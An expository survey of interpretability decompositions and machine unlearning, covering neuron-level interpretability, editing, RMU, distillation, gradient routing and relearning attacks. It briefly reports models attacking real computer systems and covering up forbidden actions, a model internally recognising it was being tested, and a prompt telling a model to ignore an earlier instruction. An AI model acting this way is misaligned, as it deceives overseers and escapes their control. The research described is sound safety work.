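In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a forum post about GPT-2, the replacement model includes the attention patterns. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current token and another called a key at each token it might attend to. The more closely a key matches the query, the more attention that token receives. The method breaks queries and keys into separate sets of features. Leaving aside constant terms, the score for a pair of tokens is then:

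score = ⅛ × sum over all pairs (i, j) of qᵢ × kⱼ × (uᵢ · vⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the activity of query feature i at one token, kⱼ is the activity of key feature j at the other token, and uᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors they contribute. Each token typically has 10 to 20 active features of each kind, so a single score combines 100 to 400 pairs. A query feature adds nothing unless a matching key feature is also active. Better features could make the list of pairs shorter and easier to read, but the interactions would remain because attention heads multiply queries by keys.

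### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the model's weights instead of its activity on a prompt. The method treats all the weights as one long vector and searches for components that add up to it:

all the weights = component 1 + component 2 + component 3 + …

Many other sets of vectors have the same sum, so training also favours sets in which only a few components are needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that the main earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was impractical because it took too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. The paper's method handled slightly larger and more complex models, and it was better at recovering the known mechanisms in toy models.

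*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops the approach further with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It is based on the observation that networks appear not to use all their parameters on every input. If different parameters do different work on different inputs, each group that works together is a good candidate for a mechanism. The method assumes that networks are modular in this sense, and the paper acknowledges that a network without such modularity could not be divided into separate functional units.

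Components that add up exactly to the weights leave no remainder, unlike autoencoders, but their effects may still not add up. Suppose a neuron's activity is the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. On some prompt, components A and B each supply an input of 0.8. The neuron's activity is 0 with either component alone and 0.6 with both. The whole 0.6 is an interaction, even though the two components add up exactly as weights.

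### The return to neurons

All these methods assume that a network's own neurons are too tangled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this assumption rests on misread evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of that evidence.

The best-known tangled neuron, in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape they share, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Researchers had also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be stored across a group of dog neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata reports that no later layer reads it.

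Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. In versions trained with newer architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. In smaller networks, the neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two *poles* separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent exceptions come from what he calls recursive generalization. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain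 "iy".

Cammarata describes the essay as informal and the estimate as a rough indication, because the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. Two critics quoted in *Media Monitor* are harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the argument as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, since one could know what every neuron in a model does and still not know how the neurons combine to write a program.

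Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about neurons by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and traced circuits directly through neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to the output, not only what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when they were moved to other layers.

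*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how much of a model's performance depends on its most active neurons. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would raise perplexity by about 6%.

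They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, and a second model used these descriptions to predict the neuron's activity token by token. When the researchers ablated a neuron and put the predicted activity in its place, they undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what strong activations do. But the test replaced only one neuron at a time. If researchers replaced thousands at once, the prediction errors could combine in ways that single replacements would not show.

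A reply by the forum author inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and counted the neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
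|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has an always-on expert, which they left untouched. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai found that the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens they received.

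These counts show that a list of interpretable neurons is far from an explanation of what a model does, though they don't show that any neuron is hard to interpret. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a token form about 41 billion pairs. Researchers would have to test these pairs, or find a good reason not to, before they could say that the neurons' effects add up.

### Why clear roles don't make effects additive

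The design of these neurons shows that a part can have a clear role and still produce strong interactions. In Llama and Qwen models, each neuron reads the stream in two ways and multiplies the results:

activity = SiLU(gate) × up

The neuron's activity is SiLU(gate) × up, where "gate" and "up" are its two readings. SiLU is a function that maps strongly negative numbers to nearly 0 and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Suppose both readings are 0 until one attention head raises the gate to 3 and another raises "up" to 2. The neuron's activity is about 5.7 with both heads working and 0 with only one. The two heads' effects on the neuron therefore don't add up, even if the neuron does a single job that is easy to describe.

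Shone and Dunlap studied a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the output, both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Although the neuron's role is clear, switching it off to make the model forget the program might also weaken the model's knowledge of the Bible, so a clear role doesn't guarantee that a neuron is specific to one capability either.

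Shone and Dunlap also found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact. The neurons could be compensating for one another when some are changed, but the same result would occur if their contributions simply added up. Suppose the right answer leads by 4 logits and each of 20 neurons contributes 0.5. The model would still answer correctly after losing any seven neurons, with a lead of 0.5, but would get the answer wrong after losing nine. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring how the lead shrinks as more neurons are removed.

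Larger parts with clear roles also interact, as the S-inhibition heads do. A precise description of a part often includes what that part depends on. Tigges and colleagues, for example, distinguish a neuron's roles by its interactions with other components, which is close to Burnston's contextualist decomposition.

### Testing the sum on a capability

Each way of dividing a model guarantees that something adds up, but in no case is it the capability:

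| Parts | What adds up by construction | What the sum leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | An approximate copy of the activity at one point in the model | The error in the copy |
| Features in an attribution graph | The inputs to each later feature, on one prompt | The transcoders' errors, and changes in attention if the patterns are fixed |
| Parameter components | The weights | Nothing, if the sum is exact |
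| MLP neurons | The output of each MLP, apart from constants | The attention heads |

Wimsatt's functional localization fallacy is easy to commit here. An autoencoder that can describe activity only as a sum of features will do so whether or not the model uses the activity that way. Its success may be real and useful, but it isn't evidence that the features' effects on a capability add up. To find out whether they do, researchers have to run the interaction test on the capability itself.

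Such a test can easily favour small parts. Suppose two heads each have an effect of 1 on a score, and their interaction is 0.5, half the size of either effect. Suppose each head is then divided into ten equal pieces, with the interaction spread evenly over the pairs of pieces from different heads. Each piece has an effect of 0.1, and each pair interacts by only 0.005, a twentieth of either piece's effect. A researcher who tested pairs would conclude that the new parts are nearly additive. But there are 100 such pairs, so their total interaction is still 0.5. A fair comparison would remove the same total amount of the model's activity under both divisions.

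Related features in Geneformer interacted strongly. No comparable measurement yet shows whether a large language model's features come closer than its heads to adding up on a capability such as mathematics.

Testing on new prompts is just as important. An equation that gives each of 1,000 features its own fixed effect can usually fit the model's scores on 500 prompts perfectly, even if the features interact, because it has more adjustable numbers than scores to fit. It may still fail on the next prompt. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum reply to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers first wanted to understand transformers partly because these models can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. Parts that add up only on ordinary text would be of little help there. Choosing different parts also would not by itself settle which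 of several working circuits describes the model.

### Do the claims become more moderate?

Wimsatt predicted that reductionist research programmes would begin with strong claims about how much the parts explain and would later moderate those claims. This is plausible because a new decomposition tends to succeed first where the parts interact weakly, and researchers find the harder cases only when they try to extend it.

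Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, which it pursued by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

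One of Lindsey's reasons is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, as Wimsatt would have expected. Most of the others are about urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. A team might change its priorities because of these urgent problems even if its decompositions were working well. The team also had not claimed that a model is nothing more than its components, since its original aim included understanding how they interact.

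Some of the newer tools do not divide the model into parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention it. The description helps an investigator understand what information is present, but it does not identify the components that produced that information or predict the effect of removing them. Lindsey considers such tools promising but not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

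Cammarata has moved in the opposite direction, from long-standing pessimism about understanding networks in detail to a very strong claim. In the companion paper, which appeared a month later, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues are more cautious and write that some neurons do have several unrelated roles. The added caution could be an early case of the moderation Wimsatt predicted, or just the usual difference between an essay and a technical paper.

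## Removing a capability from a trained model

A capability that depends on how a model's parts are organized may seem harder to remove than one that is just a sum, but it can be easier. Suppose every attention head contributed a small and roughly equal amount to a capability. Cutting a tenth of the heads would remove about a tenth of it. To remove all of it, a developer would have to cut every head, which would destroy the model. Wimsatt's oscillator, on the other hand, stops as soon as someone disconnects the coil. (A sum can also have an obvious place to cut if the contributions are very unequal, like the weight of the net with the lead sinker.)

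A capability that fails Wimsatt's conditions is therefore not necessarily hard to remove. Removal is difficult when the capability's parts duplicate each other, when other capabilities also use those parts, or when the model can easily learn the capability again.

### Four tests of removal

The consequences for removal depend on which condition fails and how:

| Condition that fails | Consequence for removal |
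|---|---|
| No interaction, because either of two parts is enough | Cutting one part changes nothing |
| No interaction, because the task requires both parts | Cutting one part is enough, but the other part remains, so less needs rebuilding |
| Rearrangement | Breaking a connection can stop the capability while every part stays in the model |
| Size | The effects of small trial cuts don't predict the effect of a large one |
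| Regrouping | Testing the planned cuts one group at a time gives the wrong total |

Removing parts that several capabilities share can affect all of those capabilities, even if the parts' contributions simply add up. Relearning is a separate problem, because it depends on how much further training can build on what remains. A capability may therefore return even when the deleted parts do not. In the earlier layer-removal experiments, for example, further training restored much of Llama's mathematical ability even though the layers were still missing.

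A developer who claims to have removed a capability should be able to show four things:

1. The capability is gone. The model fails at the task however someone words or formats it.
2. Other capabilities remain, including closely related ones.
3. The rest of the network does not compensate, as the backup heads that Gong and colleagues studied do when the name movers are missing.
4. Brief retraining does not restore the capability.

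The third test overlaps with the first, since a model that compensates immediately will still succeed at the task. But compensation may appear only on prompts the developer didn't try. A model might also reach the same result in another way, such as by combining knowledge the developer didn't remove.

The fourth test needs a baseline, because almost any model can learn a skill with enough training. The natural baseline is a similar model that never had the capability. If the edited model relearns the capability much faster than the baseline model learns it, some of what supported the capability must still be in the edited model.

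The five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B partly pass the first test, since ablating them removes about half of the ability, and they do well on the second. Bair and colleagues damaged the model to locate the capability and did not present this as unlearning, which aims to remove something reliably.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether locating single facts in a model helps a developer remove them, and found almost no evidence that it does.

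*Causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, is used to locate facts in a model. The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a sentence to hide it from the model. In one example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. The layers that bring back the most probability seem to carry the fact.

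*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether causal tracing, a method for locating facts in a model, identifies the best layers to edit. The study used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It changed them with ROME, which alters the weights of a single MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing were a good guide, edits would work best at the layers where it had located the fact. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME, the correlation between the tracing results and the success of the edits was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the success of the edits, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

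These figures make the failure look somewhat worse than it was. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

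They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They would have found this surprising, because earlier work suggested that transformers cannot tolerate layer swaps. Garcia's later experiments make it less surprising, since some neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B can be swapped with almost no effect.

Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing measure different things, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where the intact model carries a fact, while editing shows where a change would alter the answer. These places can differ because a change at any point between the fact and the answer can alter the answer. If the change is made close to the output, the fact may remain intact earlier in the model.

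### Aiming at the source

In the account of factual recall used in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), certain MLPs first look up what the model has learned about a person and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. The paper argues that tracing methods tend to select these later components when they measure only the effect on the output.

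Guo and colleagues tested this on athletes and their sports, using three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the lookup stage, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. They then trained the models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the lookup layers or only the components that tracing had selected.

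Afterwards they retrained the models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so any improvement on the second half had to come from knowledge still in the models. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information when the edits were based on tracing, but only about 20% when they targeted the lookup layers. After some of the tracing-based edits, the classifiers could still identify the true sport from the early layers almost every time.

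This comparison worked on only one of the researchers' tasks. On a more varied set of facts, the models relearned very little, whichever components the researchers had changed. But when they changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining on half of the players taught the model the rule for the rest.

Nobody knows exactly where an ordinary model stores a fact, so it is hard to check how accurately an unlearning method targets the weights that store it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to store invented people's personal details in weights chosen beforehand. They then measured how well each unlearning method's changes picked out those weights. A perfect score is 1, and random changes would score 0.5.

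When methods were tested on making the 1-billion-parameter model forget email addresses, no existing method scored much above chance. SimNPO, which forgot the most of these, scored 0.515. Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple method to the right weights, and it scored 0.915. It forgot slightly more than SimNPO, and it also leaked the fewest forgotten addresses when they trained the models further on other people's details.

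For numerical details, however, removal by SimNPO held up under further training just as well as removal by the method with perfect information, so accurate targeting did not always matter. Boglioni and colleagues concede that ordinary models may not store memories in such well-defined places. Their work and that of Guo and colleagues concern individual facts, and a capability such as programming may have no comparable source to target.

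### How the main methods work

Many unlearning methods use a *forget set*, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, which contains examples of what it should keep. They do not first try to locate the knowledge in the model.

The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, note that this also disrupts unrelated knowledge and can make the whole model collapse. *Gradient difference* tries to prevent this by minimizing

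(error on the retain set) − (error on the forget set)

The second error has no upper limit, so the method can keep lowering the total by making the model worse on the forget set. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is a more stable alternative that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers. SimNPO is a simplified version.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations. It changes the weights to minimize the sum of two terms:

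(squared distance between the activation on hazardous text and a fixed random vector) + (squared distance between the activation on harmless text and its original value)

The first term scrambles what later layers receive when the text is hazardous. The second keeps everything else as it was.

In the *task vector* method, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model, rather than adding it as in model merging. As with merging, a precise change to the weights may not produce an equally precise change in capabilities.

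### Scores before and after further training

Most tests of these methods use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Bair and colleagues could not trace Llama-3.1-8B's performance on WMDP to a few attention heads. Researchers usually use MMLU to check whether the model's general knowledge is intact. Guessing gives about 25% on either test. A low WMDP score is limited evidence of removal, because the test measures whether a model can pick the right answer from a list, not whether it could help someone carry out an attack.

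Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied twelve methods to four models. They also tested the models on subjects close to the hazardous ones, such as college biology and virology, which a model should still know afterwards. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. Adaptive RMU adjusts the size of the random vector, and DPO is the preference-training method that NPO is modelled on.

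| Method | Hazardous biology after unlearning | Hazardous biology after further training | Ordinary biology after unlearning | Other subjects after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | – | 77.5 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 60.0 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 47.5 | 61.4 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 72.5 | 62.9 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 64.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
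| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 27.2 | 22.5 | 24.0 |

RMU brought the hazardous score close to guessing and lowered the score on other subjects by only one point. It also lowered the score on ordinary biology by 17.5 points, although that figure comes from a small number of questions. From the first and last columns alone, RMU would look like a success. After modest further training, the model regained nearly all its hazardous knowledge. Its score on ordinary biology also returned to 77.5%, so much of that loss was temporary too.

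Gradient ascent and gradient difference left these models scoring no better than guessing on every subject. Further training restored little or nothing, so both methods appear to pass the fourth test, but the resistance to relearning came from this general collapse. It is evidence of removal only if the model also passes the second test. Even a collapse may not last, because in another model, Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent left general knowledge scores close to guessing, yet further training restored an average of 16.5 points on the hazardous questions.

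Results also varied widely between models. RMU lowered the hazardous biology score to 27.4% in Zephyr-7B but didn't lower it in Qwen3-32B, which scored 81.5% before and 83.0% afterwards. A developer therefore can't assume a method that worked on one model will work on another.

The second test can also miss damage. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much each method changed the sensitivity of the model's predictions to its weights. For DPO, the change was more than twice as large on text about the neighbouring subjects as on the hazardous text, though accuracy on those subjects fell by only 6.6%. The larger change might be damage that the test questions didn't detect, or it might be harmless. Across the twelve methods, selectivity measured from these changes had almost no correlation with selectivity measured from test scores.

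Comparing how much each model relearns can be misleading as well. The DPO model regained 5.7 points in hazardous biology and the RMU model 36.5, but DPO had removed only 5.7 points. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing versions of a model that have forgotten equally well. Its own method, which acts on minor components of the model's internal representations, still left lower accuracy after retraining.

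Other recent methods reportedly have more lasting effects too. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), brief retraining raised the accuracy of a model treated with NPO on hazardous biology from 26% to 51%, while a model treated with the paper's method stayed at 26%. Such results apply to the kinds of retraining the researchers tried, and other kinds might be more effective.

Methods that resist relearning can also damage a model's other capabilities. *SAUL* (2026) compares four methods, each tuned to bring WMDP scores down to about 25%. Three left the model with an MMLU score between 53.5% and 54.2%. The fourth, designed to resist relearning, left it with 41.4%.

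### Suppressing a capability or deleting it

These results fit a distinction between suppressing a capability, which stops the model from showing it, and deleting what supports it. A suppressed capability can pass the first two tests. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model runs and leaves every weight unchanged. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous cybersecurity from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than one point. This could be useful in a product the developer controls, but all the knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone who had them could run the model without the redirection.

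An instruction in the prompt is even easier to undo. *DUET* (2026) used an optimized instruction to make a model stop answering questions about Harry Potter. The instruction reduced the model's score from 40.0 to 4.5, but a second instruction to ignore the first brought it back to 37.6. In a model trained to behave this way without the instruction, the second instruction raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. Training the behaviour into the weights therefore protected it against a change of prompt, but might not protect it against retraining.

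RMU changes the weights, but it may still mainly suppress hazardous knowledge. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of its effect comes from noise added to the residual stream when the text is hazardous, rather than from directly removing the knowledge. The rapid recovery in Llama-3.1-8B is consistent with this.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide the clearest evidence that a model's behaviour does not show whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second one, the *oracle*, on English only. They then trained the first model to imitate the oracle until the two gave nearly identical predictions on both languages. Judged by its outputs, the first model had unlearned Korean perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean, the first relearned the language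 much faster than the oracle learned it.

A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the oracle, served as a comparison. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The result was the same with multiplication and division in place of Korean. Two models can therefore behave alike and still differ greatly in how close they are to a capability, depending on the weights they started from.

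This suggests a way of deleting a capability without finding it. A developer first suppresses the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model from random weights to imitate the suppressed one, a step called *distillation*. The new model picks up the capabilities that the first one displays, but not what remains hidden in its weights. Lee and colleagues found that distilled models were much slower to relearn the capability than models that had only gone through unlearning. In some cases they were nearly as slow as models trained on data from which the researchers had removed the unwanted material.

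Since training a new model from scratch is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random weights

α controls how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the random weights. The model is unchanged when α is 0 and starts again from random weights when both are 1. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more computation. At its strongest setting in the small-scale experiments, UNDO was about as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation.

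The results on WMDP were less impressive. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B slower to relearn hazardous knowledge but lowered its MMLU score by an average of 4.9 points, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in its original training.

Distillation also depends on how well the unlearning before it worked. In the arithmetic experiments, one unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on the problems it should keep and 1.3% on the problems it should lose. RMU, another method, left the model with 62% and 6.8%, and the model distilled from that one was less resistant to relearning. Presumably, any of the capability that still shows in the suppressed model's outputs can pass to the new model.

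UNDO weakens the case for localization in one respect. Guo and colleagues made unlearning last longer by targeting particular layers, but UNDO damages weights throughout the network and then uses imitation to rebuild only what the developer wants. A capability could therefore be spread over the whole network and still be removable, though removing it would take a lot of computation. However, this works only if the unwanted capability is separate enough from the wanted ones that a model can display them without it.

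### Dangerous skills made from harmless ones

Barez and colleagues think this separation is the main obstacle for *dual-use* capabilities, which have both harmful and beneficial uses. They distinguish knowledge, which is often local, from capabilities, which combine several pieces of knowledge. A model that has forgotten how to write a particular kind of cyberattack might work it out again from ordinary programming concepts. Similarly, a model that has lost one way to make a chemical might find another from harmless knowledge.

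Suppose a dangerous task requires three skills, each of which works 90% of the time and also serves harmless tasks. If failures are independent, the model succeeds at the dangerous task 73% of the time. To bring this down to 5%, a developer could reduce one skill to 6%, which would ruin every harmless task that needs it, or reduce all three to 37%, which would seriously damage many more tasks. If the dangerous task also required a fact with no other use, deleting that fact would stop the task with almost no effect on harmless tasks.

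A developer might thus try to delete specialized facts, general skills, or only the dangerous combination of skills. Deleting specialized facts does the least harm to the model's other abilities, and it works as long as the model can't derive the facts from what it still knows and the user can't supply them. Deleting general skills does the most harm, because it affects everything built on them. The third option keeps every skill but prevents the dangerous combination. In a fixed mechanism such as the oscillator, this would just mean breaking a connection. But if a model combines the skills through general reasoning, it uses that same reasoning to combine them for harmless purposes, and there may be no separate connection to break.

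A small drop in a model's success rate at each step can make it fail at long tasks, but this would affect long harmless projects just as much as harmful ones. In the earlier ten-step example, lowering each step's success rate from 99% to 90% makes the whole task fail most of the time. A user who can check each step could also undo the effect, because a single retry raises a step's success rate from 90% back to 99% if the attempts are independent.

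Removal can also make a model less safe, because its safeguards may depend on some of the same knowledge that makes it dangerous. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognize them in other people's code or avoid them in its own.

They also note that the same information can be suitable for one user and dangerous for another. A cybersecurity professional may need details that a developer would rather not give to everyone. Suppression has an advantage over deletion because a developer who runs the model on her own servers can lift the suppression for people she trusts. Once she releases the weights, she can no longer choose who has access.

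## Training a model so that its capabilities can be separated

The methods in the previous section start from a model that was trained without any attempt to keep its capabilities separate. A developer could instead plan from the start to remove capabilities, by controlling which parts of the network learn from which text or by leaving some text out.

Wimsatt's example of meiosis is a precedent, because in meiosis the parts are nearly independent as a result of how the system is organized. Following the geneticist Richard Lewontin, Wimsatt thinks evolution depends on this kind of "quasi-independence", which lets selection change one trait without disrupting the others. A developer who wants to delete one capability and keep the rest needs a similar independence between the model's capabilities.

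Even in meiosis, the separation is incomplete. Suppose half of a population has the genotype AABB and the other half aabb, the two genes are on different chromosomes, and the animals mate at random. The first generation produces only AB and ab gametes, 50% of each. If the genes were fully independent, AB, Ab, aB and ab gametes would each make up 25%. But only animals that inherited both AB and ab can produce new combinations, so the share of AB gametes falls to 37.5% in the next generation and 31.25% in the one after, halving its distance from 25% each time.

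### Sending updates to chosen parts

In ordinary training, the model makes a prediction, and the training program works backwards from the error to calculate each weight's *gradient*, which is how much a small change in that weight would change the error. The program uses these gradients to adjust all the weights, so any example can change any part of the network.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling these updates. Their method multiplies the signal that travels backwards along each connection by a number α, which can differ from one example to the next:

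signal reaching part v = sum over every part u that v feeds into of α × (signal reaching u) × (effect of v on u)

This is ordinary training if α is 1 everywhere. The example cannot change anything through a connection where α is 0. The method affects only the updates, so the model still uses the whole network to make predictions.

Their simplest experiment used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds the pictures from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty to keep most of the numbers small. A separate decoder that received only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every picture of a digit from 0 to 4. This separation would not have arisen by itself. When they trained a network on only one group of digits, its 32 numbers still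 held enough information to rebuild the other group.

In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the updates for the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. That entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed the updates for those words there. They call this *absorption*. Once a part of the network helps with one subject, it also reduces the model's errors on related text, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

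Absorption could be very useful, because no developer can label every harmful document. To test it, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. They added neurons to the model, routed the forest stories to them, deleted these neurons after training, and repaired the damage with a little more training on other stories. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed more of the knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. When they labelled all the forest stories, the model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to retraining. After allowing for the general damage, the model trained with gradient routing was only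 about as resistant as one treated with RMU.

They also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million parameters by routing just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "PCR". The table shows how much the model's prediction error rose after they deleted the chosen part, and again after they briefly trained the model on general text and on two hazardous examples.

| Text | Rise in error after deletion | Rise after further training |
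|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Hazardous biology, ignoring the 20 routed tokens | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| General educational text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

The deletion itself hurt the model's performance more on general text than on hazardous biology, so the deleted part was not specific to virology. After the further training, perplexity was about 20% higher on hazardous biology than before the deletion, and 3% higher on general text. Some of this difference may come from the training rather than from where the knowledge was stored, since the model saw much more general text than hazardous text during that training. The small gap between the first two rows is better evidence for absorption, because it shows the effect extended well beyond the routed tokens.

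### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of the method that disrupts training less. Blocking the backward signal at one part also changes the updates of everything behind it. They instead calculate all the gradients normally and then set some of them to zero. In each layer they reserve one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons for the unwanted subject. What happens next depends on the label:

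| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Other subject | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| No label | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the second row prepares the model for this by making the rest of the network learn to work without those weights.

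After this training, the model's other capabilities work without the reserved weights, but the unwanted capability still uses the whole network, and the reserved neurons would be useless alone. The network therefore does not have to be nearly decomposable.

Shilov and colleagues tested how well the method tolerates missing labels by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its Spanish capability. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives 0.7%, which they call the *leakage*. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from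 everything the filter misses.

Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the largest current models have trillions of parameters. English and Spanish are also easier to separate than most pairs of capabilities, since many of their tokens differ.

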